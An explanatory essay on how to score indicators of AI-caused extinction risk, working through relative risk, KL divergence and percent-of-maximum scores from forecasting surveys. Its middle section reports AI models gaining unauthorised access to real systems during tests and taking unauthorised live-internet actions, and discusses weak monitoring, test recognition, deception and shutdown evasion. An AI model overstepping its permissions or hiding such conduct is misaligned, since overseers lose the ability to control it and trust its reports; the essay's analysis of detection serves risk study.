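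Joining alternatives with OR makes an indicator more likely to occur but usually weakens its link to extinction. If two alternatives can't both happen, the relative risk of the combined question is the average of their relative risks, weighted by likelihood. For example, combining an alternative that has a 2% chance and a relative risk of 5 with one that has an 18% chance and a relative risk of 1.2 gives a question with a 20% chance and a relative risk of 1.58. The combination is ten times as likely as the first alternative alone, but learning that either alternative had happened would raise the forecast by only 58%.

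When a question is worded negatively, adding requirements makes a yes *more* likely. CX70 resolves yes if *no* AI system by 2070 is highly capable, passes the leading alignment tests and has the confidence of safety researchers, so each added requirement makes it harder for a system to qualify and prevent a yes. A yes could also mean either that powerful AI exists and nobody can align it, or that nobody has built powerful AI at all. Most people worried about AI would find the second outcome reassuring.

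The question writers deliberately changed thresholds, conditions and deadlines to avoid extreme probabilities. One expert had imagined the heads of safety teams at leading organisations giving a 95% chance that general AI built with existing techniques would lead to extinction. The finished question requires a median answer above 50%. Another expert had imagined a major AI disaster by 2040 that led the United States, China and others to coordinate closely on alignment. The writers dropped the disaster and moved the deadline to 2050. The finished question requires only an intergovernmental organisation that includes both countries, has a budget of at least $20 million and has leaders who understand the risk. The extra time and fewer conditions make a yes more likely, but the question no longer covers the sequence of events the expert described.

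The writers raised other thresholds, presumably because they thought AI systems spending $1 million a year on their own was so likely that a question about it would not be informative. One of the new alternatives requires an executive at a company with at least $500 million in annual revenue to state that AI performs at least 40% of the company's purchasing autonomously. Raising thresholds makes sense if the aim is to learn from the answer, but it means the list no longer records only what experts thought was important.

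### The event and the report of it

An event can happen without anyone outside the organisation concerned finding out. A forecaster waiting for an indicator learns only whether it has been *reported*, and this can make a large difference to the indicator's value.

Suppose P(U) is 1%, the indicator has a 20% chance of occurring, and its relative risk is 3. The forecast rises to 3% if the indicator occurs and falls to 0.5% if it doesn't. One measure of the indicator's value is percent of maximum (POM), which is how much a forecaster expects to learn from the indicator as a share of how much they would expect to learn from the answer to U. If every occurrence is reported, the POM is about 6.9%.

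Now suppose that only half of all occurrences come to light. Assume too that there are no false reports and that the chance of a report has nothing to do with U. A report still raises the forecast to 3%, but the chance of getting one is now 10%. Silence has become harder to interpret. It covers the 80% of worlds in which nothing happened and another 10% in which the event happened unseen, so the forecast after silence falls only to about 0.78%:

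P(U|no report) = (1% − 10% × 3%) ÷ 90% ≈ 0.78%

Missing half the occurrences lowers the POM to about 2.8%, a loss of about 60% of the indicator's value, because fewer occurrences are reported and the lack of a report is weaker evidence that the event did not happen.

False reports do less damage in this example. If every real occurrence is reported, but so is a false one in a tenth of the worlds where the indicator does not occur, the forecast after a report is about 2.3% and the POM is about 5%.

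The assumption that reporting has nothing to do with U may be too optimistic. Suppose half of all occurrences are still reported, but only one in six is reported in worlds that end in extinction, perhaps because developers there are more secretive or their AI systems are better at hiding things. Then 10% of worlds contain a report, and 0.1% contain both a report and an extinction. The forecast after a report is 0.1% divided by 10%, or 1%, which is the same as before the report, even though the event itself is as closely linked to extinction as it was under the original assumption.

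This matters more for some events than for others. A million deaths would be hard to hide, though people might argue about the cause, but successful deception by an AI system leaves nothing to report. ZD30, which concerns deceptive behaviour, deals with this by relying on what investigators and companies publish. One of its alternatives requires only a public report from a top developer that one of its leading systems behaved deceptively. The deception need not have happened in ordinary use, as the expert had imagined it would, so a company that tested carefully and published the results could trigger the warning while a careless company did not.

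### What developers find, and when

A developer can be unaware of incidents involving its own models. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and that the search had missed a set of others. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff found a fourth incident, from January.

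Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. That is fairly good evidence that few similar cases remain in those records, but a search for web addresses would miss misconduct that didn't involve the internet. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company also disclosed in its August risk report that it had been late to notice an eleven-month gap in a classifier relevant to chemical and biological risks.

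In October, METR published the most direct assessment of whether Anthropic would notice a serious problem. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. Their best guess was that the conclusion was correct, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also thought, based on examples withheld from the public version, that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

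The review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the risk report, and Anthropic could veto publication, although it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR had already raised a similar doubt in a 2025 review, saying that Claude Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of misaligned reasoning without this becoming obvious in Anthropic's evaluations, though it thought this unlikely. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists related limitations, including that models may have stronger covert abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

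When an indicator depends on a developer's assessment of its own models, its value as evidence depends on how reliably the developer's methods detect danger. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that a company's models are dangerous, and the company then reports that the risk is low. If the company's methods would catch a real danger nine times out of ten, the outsider's estimate should fall to about 1%. If they would catch it only half the time, the estimate should fall to about 5%.

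### Secrecy and reporting duties

Even when a developer knows the answer, it may not be free or willing to publish the evidence. METR had much fuller access for a later study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could speed up other developers. Much of the redacted evidence was also ambiguous, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it.

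A company's published danger threshold can be hard to use as a resolution criterion, because it may be unclear whether a model has crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If evaluators with private data cannot reach a firmer conclusion, a forecasting platform would struggle to settle the question. Companies also revise their thresholds. Anthropic's August report lists updated ones for both automated AI research and new biological and chemical weapons, so a question that relied on either would have to specify the version.

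Reporting laws may make it a little easier to establish that an incident occurred. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

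These duties make it harder to conceal a known incident but do much less to reveal unknown ones. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, so for an event like Anthropic's in January, they would have begun in August. The law's definition also centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk, and would probably exclude an intrusion that hurt nobody. The reports are confidential, and the state will publish only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. Officials could therefore know that an indicator had occurred while a public forecasting question about it stayed open. A duty that starts at discovery may also give a company a reason not to look hard for incidents, particularly if new restrictions would follow.

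Reports from other organisations can fill part of the gap. On 4 August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. An indicator that can be established by reports from developers, regulators or independent testers is more likely to be observed than one that depends on a single company.

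### Delay and lead time

An indicator's *lead time* is the time left to act once the answer is known. Delays in detection, publication and resolution all reduce it, so a late report can be almost as useless as none. Anthropic's January incident appeared in its public assessment about eight months later, in September. METR published its judgement about the models of 15 July sixteen weeks later, on 5 November. Delays of this length hardly matter to someone who expects the dangerous period to begin in 2070, but they matter a great deal to someone who expects it within two or three years.

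The wording can add much longer delays. CX50 can't resolve yes until a panel has judged the world's response, which may not happen until two years after the million deaths. One expert's sign for 2040 was a race between states to develop AI, on the scale of the Apollo programme. Part of the finished question depends on whether historians agree by 2060 that such a race had happened or was under way by 2040. Historians would probably judge this better than anyone writing at the time, but they might not agree until twenty years later, when it would be too late to slow the race.

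A question with a 2030 deadline can resolve yes as soon as the event becomes known, but it can't resolve no until the deadline has passed. In the example with perfect reporting, the estimate could jump to 3% in any year, but it would fall to 0.5% gradually as time ran out.

Question writers can recover some lead time by accepting the first credible report instead of waiting for a full inquiry. This would produce more false alarms, but in the worked example a false alarm in one world out of ten did less harm than missing half of the real events. The balance would be different for a rare indicator, because if the event had a 1% chance, the same rate of false alarms would produce about ten false reports for every true one.

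## Scoring strength of link against likelihood

Once an indicator has a fixed wording, a forecaster can say how likely it is and how far it would move the forecast of U. It is harder to compare a likely indicator that has a weak link to U with an unlikely one that has a strong link. McCaslin and colleagues combine the two properties in a score called the *value of information* (VOI), the change a forecaster expects in their own belief about U from learning the indicator's answer. Forecasters can calculate it using only their own estimates of P(U), P(c) and P(U|c). Because these estimates are opinions, two people can give the same indicator very different scores.

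### From three forecasts to one score

The three numbers determine a fourth, P(U|¬c), which is the forecast if the indicator does not occur. The forecasts for the two answers have to average back to P(U), so

P(U|¬c) = [P(U) − P(c) × P(U|c)] ÷ [1 − P(c)]

The first bracket is the risk that remains after we subtract the worlds in which the indicator occurs and U follows. The second is the share of worlds in which the indicator does not occur.

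The remaining risk can't be negative, so P(U|c) ≤ P(U) ÷ P(c). This is the coherence limit, which also applied in the interviews. There is also a lower limit, but it affects only people who think U quite likely. Someone who puts U at 60% and the indicator at 50% can't put U below 20% if the indicator resolves yes, because even certain extinction if it resolves no would contribute only 50 of the 60 percentage points. McCaslin and colleagues built a check for the upper limit into their main survey and contacted anyone whose answers still exceeded it at the end.

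The next step is to measure how far each answer would move the forecast. The score uses *Kullback-Leibler divergence* (KL), a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a yes-or-no question, the divergence of a new forecast from an old one is

KL(new‖old) = new × log(new ÷ old) + (1 − new) × log((1 − new) ÷ (1 − old))

Each logarithm compares the new probability of an outcome with the old one, and the new probabilities serve as weights. KL is zero if the forecast doesn't change and positive if it rises or falls. A logarithmic scoring rule scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Under this rule, if the new forecast is right, KL is the average number of points the forecaster gains by switching to it.

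VOI averages the movements on the two possible answers:

VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U|c)‖P(U)) + (1 − P(c)) × KL(P(U|¬c)‖P(U))

The first term is the gain if the indicator occurs, multiplied by the chance that it does. The second term is the gain if the indicator doesn't occur, multiplied by the chance that it doesn't.

The result is hard to interpret on its own because it depends so much on where the forecaster starts. McCaslin and colleagues imagine a forecaster called Adeeb who puts U at one in a million. By the coherence limit, Adeeb can't expect more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever seeing evidence that would raise the forecast to 0.1%. Even a perfect indicator would therefore have a tiny VOI for Adeeb. The most anyone can learn about U is the answer to U itself, and the VOI of that answer is the *entropy* of U:

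H(U) = −P(U) × log P(U) − (1 − P(U)) × log(1 − P(U))

Entropy is highest at 50% and falls towards zero as the forecaster approaches certainty. A forecaster who puts U at 25% has about 70 times as much to learn as one who puts it at 0.1%. Dividing VOI by entropy gives the percent of maximum (POM), which allows a fairer comparison between the two forecasters.

An example from the institute's 2023 project on disagreement shows the whole calculation. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describe an imaginary forecaster, Alice. In that project, U was existential catastrophe, which includes a permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. Alice puts U at 20%. She gives a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show behaviour aimed at copying itself and avoiding shutdown, and if that happened she would raise her forecast to 28%. Her forecast if it doesn't happen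 must then be

(20% − 35% × 28%) ÷ 65% ≈ 15.7%

With logarithms to base 2, which give answers in bits, the two divergences are

KL(28%‖20%) = 0.28 × log(1.4) + 0.72 × log(0.9) ≈ 0.0265

KL(15.7%‖20%) = 0.157 × log(0.785) + 0.843 × log(1.054) ≈ 0.0089

The VOI is 0.35 × 0.0265 + 0.65 × 0.0089, or about 0.0150 bits. The entropy of a 20% forecast is 0.722 bits, so the POM is 2.08%, the figure Rosenberg and colleagues give. Alice would learn roughly a fiftieth as much from this indicator as from being told whether the catastrophe will happen. The share is small because she would still be very unsure after seeing the indicator's result. Her forecast would rise eight percentage points to 28% if the event happened and fall to 15.7% if it didn't.

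A POM of 10% is already high. To reach it, a sceptic whose forecast starts at 1% would need something like an indicator with a 20% chance of occurring, which would raise the forecast to 3.4% if it occurred and lower it to 0.4% if it didn't.

The base of the logarithm affects raw VOI but not POM. Rosenberg and colleagues used base 10 and report Alice's VOI as 0.0045. Dai and colleagues, who scored the indicators written by language models, used base 2. Multiplying the base-10 VOI scores by about 3.3 makes them comparable with the base-2 scores.

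Some practitioners would rather keep incoherent answers than correct them. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, a forum post about work done with Rajashree Agrawal, recommends asking for P(U|¬c) directly as a fourth number. In its example, an expert starts at 10%, thinks about a related event, and then gives two conditional forecasts that average to 13%. The post treats the discrepancy as a sign that the event is informative. But if the expert now said 13% whether or not the event occurred, learning the outcome would not change the forecast, yet the formula would still give a POM of about 1.4% if 10% were kept as the starting forecast. The expert has already learned something by thinking about the event, so it would be better to make 13% the new starting forecast and calculate from there.

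The post also warns, correctly, that an indicator must not share its criteria with U. An event that amounted to extinction under another name would have a POM of 100%. The formula contains no dates, so it would not penalise such an event for arriving too late.

### Certainty and surprise

VOI can also be defined as the expected fall in entropy, and Dai and colleagues prove that the two definitions always give the same average. They can differ sharply for a single answer. In Dai and colleagues' example, a scandal cuts an observer's forecast that a candidate will win from 90% to 50%. The observer has learned a lot but is now less certain, so entropy rises by 0.53 bits, while the KL gain is 0.74 bits. In a footnote, McCaslin and colleagues treat the two as equal when the indicator occurs, but that is true only after averaging over both answers.

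The difference matters for extinction because nearly every warning sign makes a sceptic less certain. If an event raised a sceptic's forecast from 0.1% to 10%, a measure that counted only movement towards certainty would treat this alarming news as a loss of information, whereas KL divergence would count it as a gain.

### How likelihood trades against relative risk

Suppose a forecaster puts U at 1% and is considering four indicators. The numbers are invented, but they cover the range found in practice, from a likely event that would change the forecast little to a very unlikely one that would change it a lot.

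| P(c) | Relative risk | Forecast if it occurs | Forecast if it doesn't | Sensitivity | POM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.5% | 0.50% | 75% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 3 | 3% | 0.50% | 60% | 6.9% |
| 5% | 10 | 10% | 0.53% | 50% | 15.2% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 50% | 0.75% | 25% | 15.0% |

The most likely indicator has the lowest score. The indicators with chances of 5% and 0.5% have almost the same score, although one is ten times as likely as the other. More than half of the VOI for the 50% indicator comes from the possibility that the event doesn't happen, while 96% of the VOI for the 0.5% indicator comes from the small chance that it does.

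If the relative risk stays at 3, more likely indicators score higher: a 5% chance gives a POM of 1.3%, a 20% chance gives 6.9% and a 30% chance gives 14.3%. To see why, suppose that only a quarter of the occurrences of the 20% indicator, chosen at random, were reported. An observer would then have a 5% chance of hearing about it, and the news would still triple the forecast. The 5% indicator is therefore equivalent to a badly reported version of the 20% one, so it can't be more informative.

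Holding sensitivity fixed reverses the result. Among three indicators that would each occur before half of all extinctions, the one with a 20% chance of occurring has a relative risk of 2.5 and a POM of 4.0%. At a 5% chance, the relative risk is 10 and the POM is 15.2%, and at 1% they are 50 and 31.5%. The rarer indicators produce fewer false alarms. The 20% indicator would occur in nearly a fifth of the worlds where humanity survives, and the 1% indicator in only about one in two hundred.

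Question writers can rarely change one property of an indicator alone, because a stricter threshold affects them all. In the invented example of deadly AI accidents, a threshold of 100 deaths gave a 40% chance and a relative risk of 1.5, and a threshold of a million deaths gave a 4% chance and a relative risk of 8. The POMs are 1.5% and 7.9%, so the stricter wording is much more informative even though it would miss more extinctions. A threshold can also be too strict. If a threshold of ten million deaths had a 0.1% chance and a relative risk of 20, its POM would be only 0.8%. The best threshold can't be found from the formula alone, so someone has to forecast on several versions.

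Likelihood also puts a ceiling on the score. For a forecaster who puts U at 1%, an indicator with a 50% chance can't have a POM above about 12.5%, and it reaches that only if it occurs in every world that ends in extinction. The ceiling is 29% for an indicator with a 20% chance and 42% for one with a 10% chance. The interviewers' rule that events should be at least 10% likely would have excluded the two best indicators in the table, but indicators that meet the rule can still score well. McCaslin and colleagues wonder whether searching among likelier events might turn up more good indicators. They could be right, because the higher ceiling for unlikely events doesn't help if nobody can think of one that scores close to it.

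These results make it difficult to take literally McCaslin and colleagues' claim that relevance to policy is proportional to strength of link and likelihood. If strength means relative risk, the obvious calculation is to multiply it by likelihood. The product is sensitivity, and the 50% indicator has the highest sensitivity of the four. Worse, an event that is certain to happen and has no bearing on extinction, such as next year's tax deadline, has a relative risk of 1, so its product is 100% and it would outrank every indicator on the list.

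Subtracting 1 from the relative risk before multiplying removes the absurdity, because an irrelevant event then scores zero. The products for the four indicators, in the order of the table, become 0.25, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.245, which puts the 0.5% indicator last instead of level with the best. The claim is still true in a weaker sense. For an indicator that raises the risk, VOI increases with either relative risk or likelihood when the other is held fixed. That makes VOI a reasonable measure of what a forecaster can learn, though it doesn't show whether learning it would change any decision.

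### The respondent with a 25% score

Answers from one of the study's eight superforecasters gave a rare indicator a very high score. The question, CX30, was whether AI systems would shut many people out of their money, votes, homes or other parts of ordinary life by 2030. The respondent gave this a 0.5% chance, but would have raised their forecast of AI-caused extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. These figures imply a forecast of about 0.05% if it didn't happen.

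The respondent would gain 0.53 bits from a yes and about 0.0002 from a no. The average gain, weighted by the probability of each answer, is 0.0029 bits. The entropy of a 0.1% forecast is only 0.0114 bits, so the POM is 25%. McCaslin and colleagues checked whether the answer was a mistake, such as a misplaced decimal point, and concluded from its components that it was probably genuine. The other respondents thought the event much more likely, at 18% on average, but would have changed their forecasts very little. Three would not have changed theirs at all, and one would have lowered it.

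Given the respondent's beliefs, 25% is a sensible score for an event they almost ruled out. Multiplying the likelihood by the relative risk of 100 gives a sensitivity of 50%, which means the respondent believes that half of all AI-caused extinctions would follow such a lockout. The lockout would also happen in fewer than one in 200 of the worlds without an extinction. A medical test that caught half the cases of a rare disease and gave so few false alarms would be useful, even though most people who took it would test negative.

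But 25% is an average of two very unequal results. There is a 99.5% chance that the lockout won't happen, in which case the respondent would gain only about 2% of what they would expect to gain from learning the answer to U. Almost all the value comes from the 0.5% chance that it does happen. An organisation that wants an indicator likely to be informative by 2030 should not choose this one based on its average.

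The score is also very sensitive to the respondent's estimates. If the conditional forecast had been 5% instead of 10%, the POM would have been under 10%, and at 1% it would have been 0.9%. Keeping the 10% but reducing the chance of the lockout from 0.5% to 0.1% lowers the POM to 4.7%. Probably no one can distinguish a 0.5% chance from a 0.1% chance for an event with no precedent, and there is no record of past forecasts that could show which was closer.

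The implied sensitivity is also hard to believe. Half of all AI-caused extinctions by 2100 would have to follow a lockout before 2030. The survey dates from 2023, so the lockout would have seven years to occur, while disasters without one would have another seventy years to develop. Someone who expects any dangerous path to begin very soon could believe this, but most sceptics expect the opposite. The coherence check could not catch the problem because the limit for this respondent was 20% and the answer was only 10%. It would have been more revealing to ask, "If AI does cause extinction by 2100, how likely is it that this happened first?" Someone who answered 5% would have to revise one of the other numbers.

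So the formula handles a rare, decisive sign correctly, but the numbers entered into it are in doubt. McCaslin and colleagues kept the answer when they averaged the group's scores, reasoning that one unusual opinion among eight may represent a real faction in a larger population. That is a fair reason to keep it, though a single answer this large can decide a group's ranking.

### Red flags and green flags

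A simpler method ignores likelihood and ranks events by how far they would move the forecast. Rosenberg and colleagues call events that would greatly raise the forecast "red flags" and events that would lower it "green flags". The table gives some of their examples, with the median forecasts of the sceptical participants, who started at 0.1%, and the worried participants, who started at 25%. The last column shows the result of applying the POM formula to those medians.

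| Event by 2030 | Group | Chance | Forecast of U if it happens | POM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills large numbers of people in two separate events, the second worse than the first | Sceptical | 0.2% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| METR or a similar body finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | Sceptical | 1% | 1% | 1.8% |
| Corporate investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level or less | Sceptical | 5% | 0.05% | 0.1% |
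| Two major powers are formally at war for at least a year | Worried | 11.5% | 40% | 1.3% |
| Most people who have studied it carefully accept a theoretical solution to alignment | Worried | 5% | 2% | 1.9% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates of the risk | Worried | 20% | 6% | 5.3% |

The two rankings differ within each group. Among the sceptics' red flags, the deadly incidents would have the larger effect, but the METR finding is five times as likely and has the higher POM. For the worried group, a solution to alignment would lower the forecast the most, to less than a tenth of its starting value. A change of mind by the researchers would lower it only to about a quarter, but is four times as likely and has nearly three times the POM.

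A score calculated from medians is only an illustration, since the median chance and the median conditional forecast may come from different people. When Rosenberg and colleagues scored each worried participant separately, the median POM was 2.4% for the researchers and 1.5% for the alignment solution. The order is the same as in the score calculated from medians, but the gap is much smaller.

Flags are better for some purposes, such as writing an emergency plan. The planner needs to know which events should trigger the plan, and once an event has happened, it no longer matters how unlikely it was. But when relative risk is used to choose what to monitor, nothing limits how extreme the top-ranked events can become. Adding another alarming condition to an event will usually raise its relative risk, and repeating this eventually produces an event that is hardly distinguishable from extinction.

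POM also gives green flags low scores when the forecast is already low. An event with a 5% chance of happening has a POM of about 0.26% if it would double a 0.1% forecast, but about 0.10% if it would halve it. A sceptic's list ranked by POM will therefore tend to consist of events that would raise the forecast.

### The likelihood ratio

Intelligence analysts often judge evidence by how *diagnostic* it is, meaning how much better it fits one hypothesis than another. Evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well can't help to choose among them. The *likelihood ratio* puts a number on this. It is the chance of seeing the indicator in a world that ends in U, divided by the chance of seeing it in a world that doesn't:

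Likelihood ratio = P(c|U) ÷ P(c|¬U)

Multiplying the odds of U by this ratio gives the new odds. For the 5% indicator in the invented table, the ratio is 50% divided by about 4.5%, or 11. The odds of extinction start at 1 to 99 and become 11 to 99, which matches the 10% forecast in the table.

One advantage of the likelihood ratio over relative risk is that people with very different starting forecasts can agree on it. Suppose a sceptic at 0.1% and a worried expert at 20% agree that an indicator has a likelihood ratio of 11. If it occurs, the sceptic moves to 1.1% and the expert to 73%. Their relative risks are about 11 and 3.7, which makes the sceptic appear to take the news far more seriously, though both interpret the evidence in the same way. The likelihood ratio and the relative risk are close only if the forecast is still low after the indicator occurs. For a sceptic who would move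 from 0.1% to 1%, it hardly matters which we use. But the 0.5% indicator in the invented table, which would raise the forecast from 1% to 50%, has a relative risk of 50 and a likelihood ratio of 99.

Dai and colleagues note that the likelihood ratio leaves out the chance that the indicator will occur. This omission doesn't matter to an analyst interpreting a message that has already been intercepted, but forecasters don't yet have the evidence an extinction indicator would provide, and may never have it. The ratio for a yes also covers only one of the two possible outcomes, since the indicator's absence has its own likelihood ratio. In the invented table, the 50% indicator and the 20% indicator have ratios of 1.5 and 3.1 if they occur, but the absence of either would be equally reassuring.

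### Counting percentage points

Another measure, which may seem more natural, is how many percentage points the forecast would move on average. The next table compares it with the others for the same four indicators, with P(U) at 1%.

| Measure | 50% chance | 20% chance | 5% chance | 0.5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative risk | 1.5 | 3 | 10 | 50 |
| Likelihood ratio if it occurs | 1.5 | 3.1 | 11 | 99 |
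| Average change, in percentage points | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Average squared change, as a share of the maximum | 0.25% | 1.0% | 4.3% | 12.2% |
| POM | 2.4% | 6.9% | 15.2% | 15.0% |

By average change, the 0.5% indicator is the worst of the four, slightly behind the 50% one. This measure doesn't reflect how the movement is distributed. A forecaster who is certain to move by half a point gets about the same score as one who will probably move by a quarter of a point but might jump by 49. Most people would say the second forecaster stands to learn more. Dai and colleagues report average change as a rough check on the size of an update, but do not count it as a measure of VOI.

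Squaring the changes before averaging gives the large jump much more weight, perhaps too much. The 0.5% indicator then scores almost three times as high as the 5% one. Average squared change is also a valid measure of VOI, with a maximum of P(U) × (1 − P(U)) instead of entropy. The near-tie between the two rare indicators therefore comes from using logarithms.

### Why logarithms suit small risks

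Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic score because many of their participants' forecasts moved between very small probabilities. In their view, a change from 0.1% to 0.2%, which doubles the risk, is often more significant than a change from 15% to 18%, which raises it by a fifth.

Using logarithms is not enough to rank a change from 0.1% to 0.2% above a change from 15% to 18%. The larger change counts 900 times as much with squared differences, and still nearly nine times as much with KL (0.0048 bits against 0.00056). The smaller change ranks higher only when we also divide by entropy, which gives it 4.9% of the maximum, against 0.8% for the larger change. So the reason given for the logarithmic score is really an argument for POM, which McCaslin and colleagues later adopted as their main measure, partly because it does not penalise people who start with a low forecast.

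One argument against giving so much weight to tiny probabilities is that changes in them affect expected deaths far less. A rise from 0.1% to 0.2% adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of extinction, while a rise from 15% to 18% adds thirty times as much. POM measures progress towards knowing the answer, and a sceptic's progress counts as much as a worried person's even when far fewer expected deaths depend on it.

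The choice between KL, squared change and absolute change can matter more for very low probabilities, such as sceptics' forecasts of extinction, than for moderate ones. For a small change, KL is roughly proportional to the squared change divided by P(U) × (1 − P(U)). That divisor varies less than threefold between 10% and 90%, so KL and squared change can't diverge much in that range, but at 0.1% it is about 250 times smaller than at 50%. When Dai and colleagues ranked eight language models by the indicators each model wrote, the same three models came top by all three measures. Only the fall in entropy gave a noticeably different order, moving GPT-5.4 from third place to sixth. But the study excluded markets whose prices stayed within ten percentage points of 0 or 100% throughout the test period, so this agreement may not extend to forecasts as low as the sceptics'.

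## What forecasters' ratings showed

McCaslin and colleagues allowed about 20 minutes to rate each question carefully. Rating all 75 questions would have taken each person 25 hours, so the team first cut the list with a quick survey.

### From 75 questions to thirteen

Eight superforecasters, who all put the probability of AI-caused extinction at 1% or less, spent about a minute forecasting each question. The researchers used these forecasts to roughly estimate each question's value of information (VOI). Five colleagues and collaborators who knew worried experts well stood in for those experts. Each stand-in ranked the ten questions they thought best for each of three periods and made quick forecasts only on those.

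The researchers reserved places for questions that scored well with the superforecasters, with the stand-ins, or with both. They gave other places to questions with a high *value of discrimination* (VOD), the amount by which two forecasters expect an indicator's answer to shrink or widen their disagreement about U. To check the screening, they drew two questions at random from those that both groups had ranked in the bottom half. They also added the most popular AI question on Metaculus for each of two periods, up to 2030 and after 2030. This gave them eleven questions from the interviews and two from Metaculus.

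The screening probably missed at least one strong candidate because it ranked questions by the superforecasters' median score. CX50, a question about AI systems killing more than a million people and the world responding inadequately, had an average POM of 6.8% in the quick survey, but almost all of that came from one respondent. A single high score has little effect on a median, and CX50 did not make the list. The researchers brought it back in a follow-up survey, together with HB30, a question about AI in the control of nuclear weapons.

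### The main survey

The same eight superforecasters rated all thirteen questions in July 2023. By then they had spent a long time arguing with worried experts in the institute's project on disagreement, so they knew the opposing case well. Eleven experts also took part but had less time. Each chose to answer three or six questions, which the survey picked at random, so only four to six experts rated each question. On average, the superforecasters put U at 0.25% and the experts put it at 16.8%.

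Respondents found the task hard, and many at first gave answers that broke the coherence limit.

The table shows the average ratings for seven of the indicators.

| Indicator | Superforecasters: P(c) | Relative risk | POM | Experts: P(c) | Relative risk | POM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CX30: AI shuts many people out of money, votes, travel, the internet or housing | 16% | 13 | 3.55% | 37% | 1.9 | 1.26% |
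| CQ30: panel judges extinction-level pathogens feasible and cheap | 39% | 1.9 | 1.37% | 25% | 0.8 | 0.18% |
| EX30: AI does much of companies' purchasing | 35% | 1.0 | 0.02% | 54% | 1.6 | 0.98% |
| CX50: AI kills over a million people, weak response | 6% | 23 | 6.34% | not rated | not rated | not rated |
| ZA50: developer tries to shut down a power-seeking AI | 38% | 2.4 | 1.59% | 54% | 1.4 | 3.00% |
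| VL70: heavy spending on AI, alignment hard, little political attention | 38% | 1.3 | 0.54% | 19% | 4.2 | 10.19% |
| CX70: no aligned, highly capable AI by 2070 | 34% | 0.8 | 0.37% | 46% | 1.5 | 14.71% |

These averages can't be read as a typical respondent's views. For CX30, multiplying the superforecasters' average likelihood by their average relative risk gives a sensitivity of over 200%, but no indicator can precede more than 100% of extinctions. This impossible result arises because the people who thought the lockout likely were not the ones who thought it would signal a much higher risk of extinction. McCaslin and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating POM for each person before averaging.

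The two highest scores among superforecasters, for CX50 and CX30, each depend on one respondent's strong opinion. For CX30, that respondent's score was 25%, while the other seven averaged about 0.5%. The experts thought the lockout more than twice as likely as the superforecasters did, but would have slightly less than doubled their forecasts if it happened. CX50 has no expert score because only superforecasters took the follow-up survey.

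CQ30 did well with the superforecasters because more of them agreed that it was informative than agreed about any other 2030 question, although nobody gave it a POM above 5.2%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that asking only whether a pathogen is feasible helps, because forecasters then don't have to guess whether anyone would want to use it. The experts would have *lowered* their forecasts slightly if CQ30 resolved yes. McCaslin and colleagues don't explain this, and with five raters it may be noise.

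ZA50 is neither very unlikely nor very alarming. The superforecasters gave it a 38% chance and would have more than doubled their forecasts of extinction risk if it happened. The experts thought it more likely. They would have changed their forecasts by a smaller proportion, but ZA50 still had a POM of 3% for them.

The groups disagreed most about CX70. Superforecasters took the absence of aligned AI in 2070 as mildly good news, probably because they expected it to mean that nobody had built highly capable AI. Most of the experts presumably imagined powerful systems that nobody could align. The experts' average relative risk of 1.5 seems too small for their POM of nearly 15%, since someone who held exactly their average views would get only about 5%. But if an expert puts U at 16.8%, gives CX70 a 50% chance and thinks AI can cause extinction only if no aligned system exists, a yes would double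 their forecast and a no would reduce it to zero, giving a POM of about 29%. Most of that value comes from the no, which would mean that somebody had built aligned AI.

EX30 was one of the questions drawn at random from the bottom half, and the superforecasters expected to learn almost nothing from it. Presumably they regard software that orders stock as an ordinary commercial product. The experts, however, ranked EX30 second among the seven questions for 2030.

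In general, superforecasters preferred indicators of visible harm, and experts preferred indicators of capability or of success and failure in alignment. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a summary of the institute's project on disagreement, describes much the same division. This only weakly confirms the pattern, because the same eight superforecasters took part in both studies and, as McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge, so did many of the worried participants.

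### Why experts preferred later indicators

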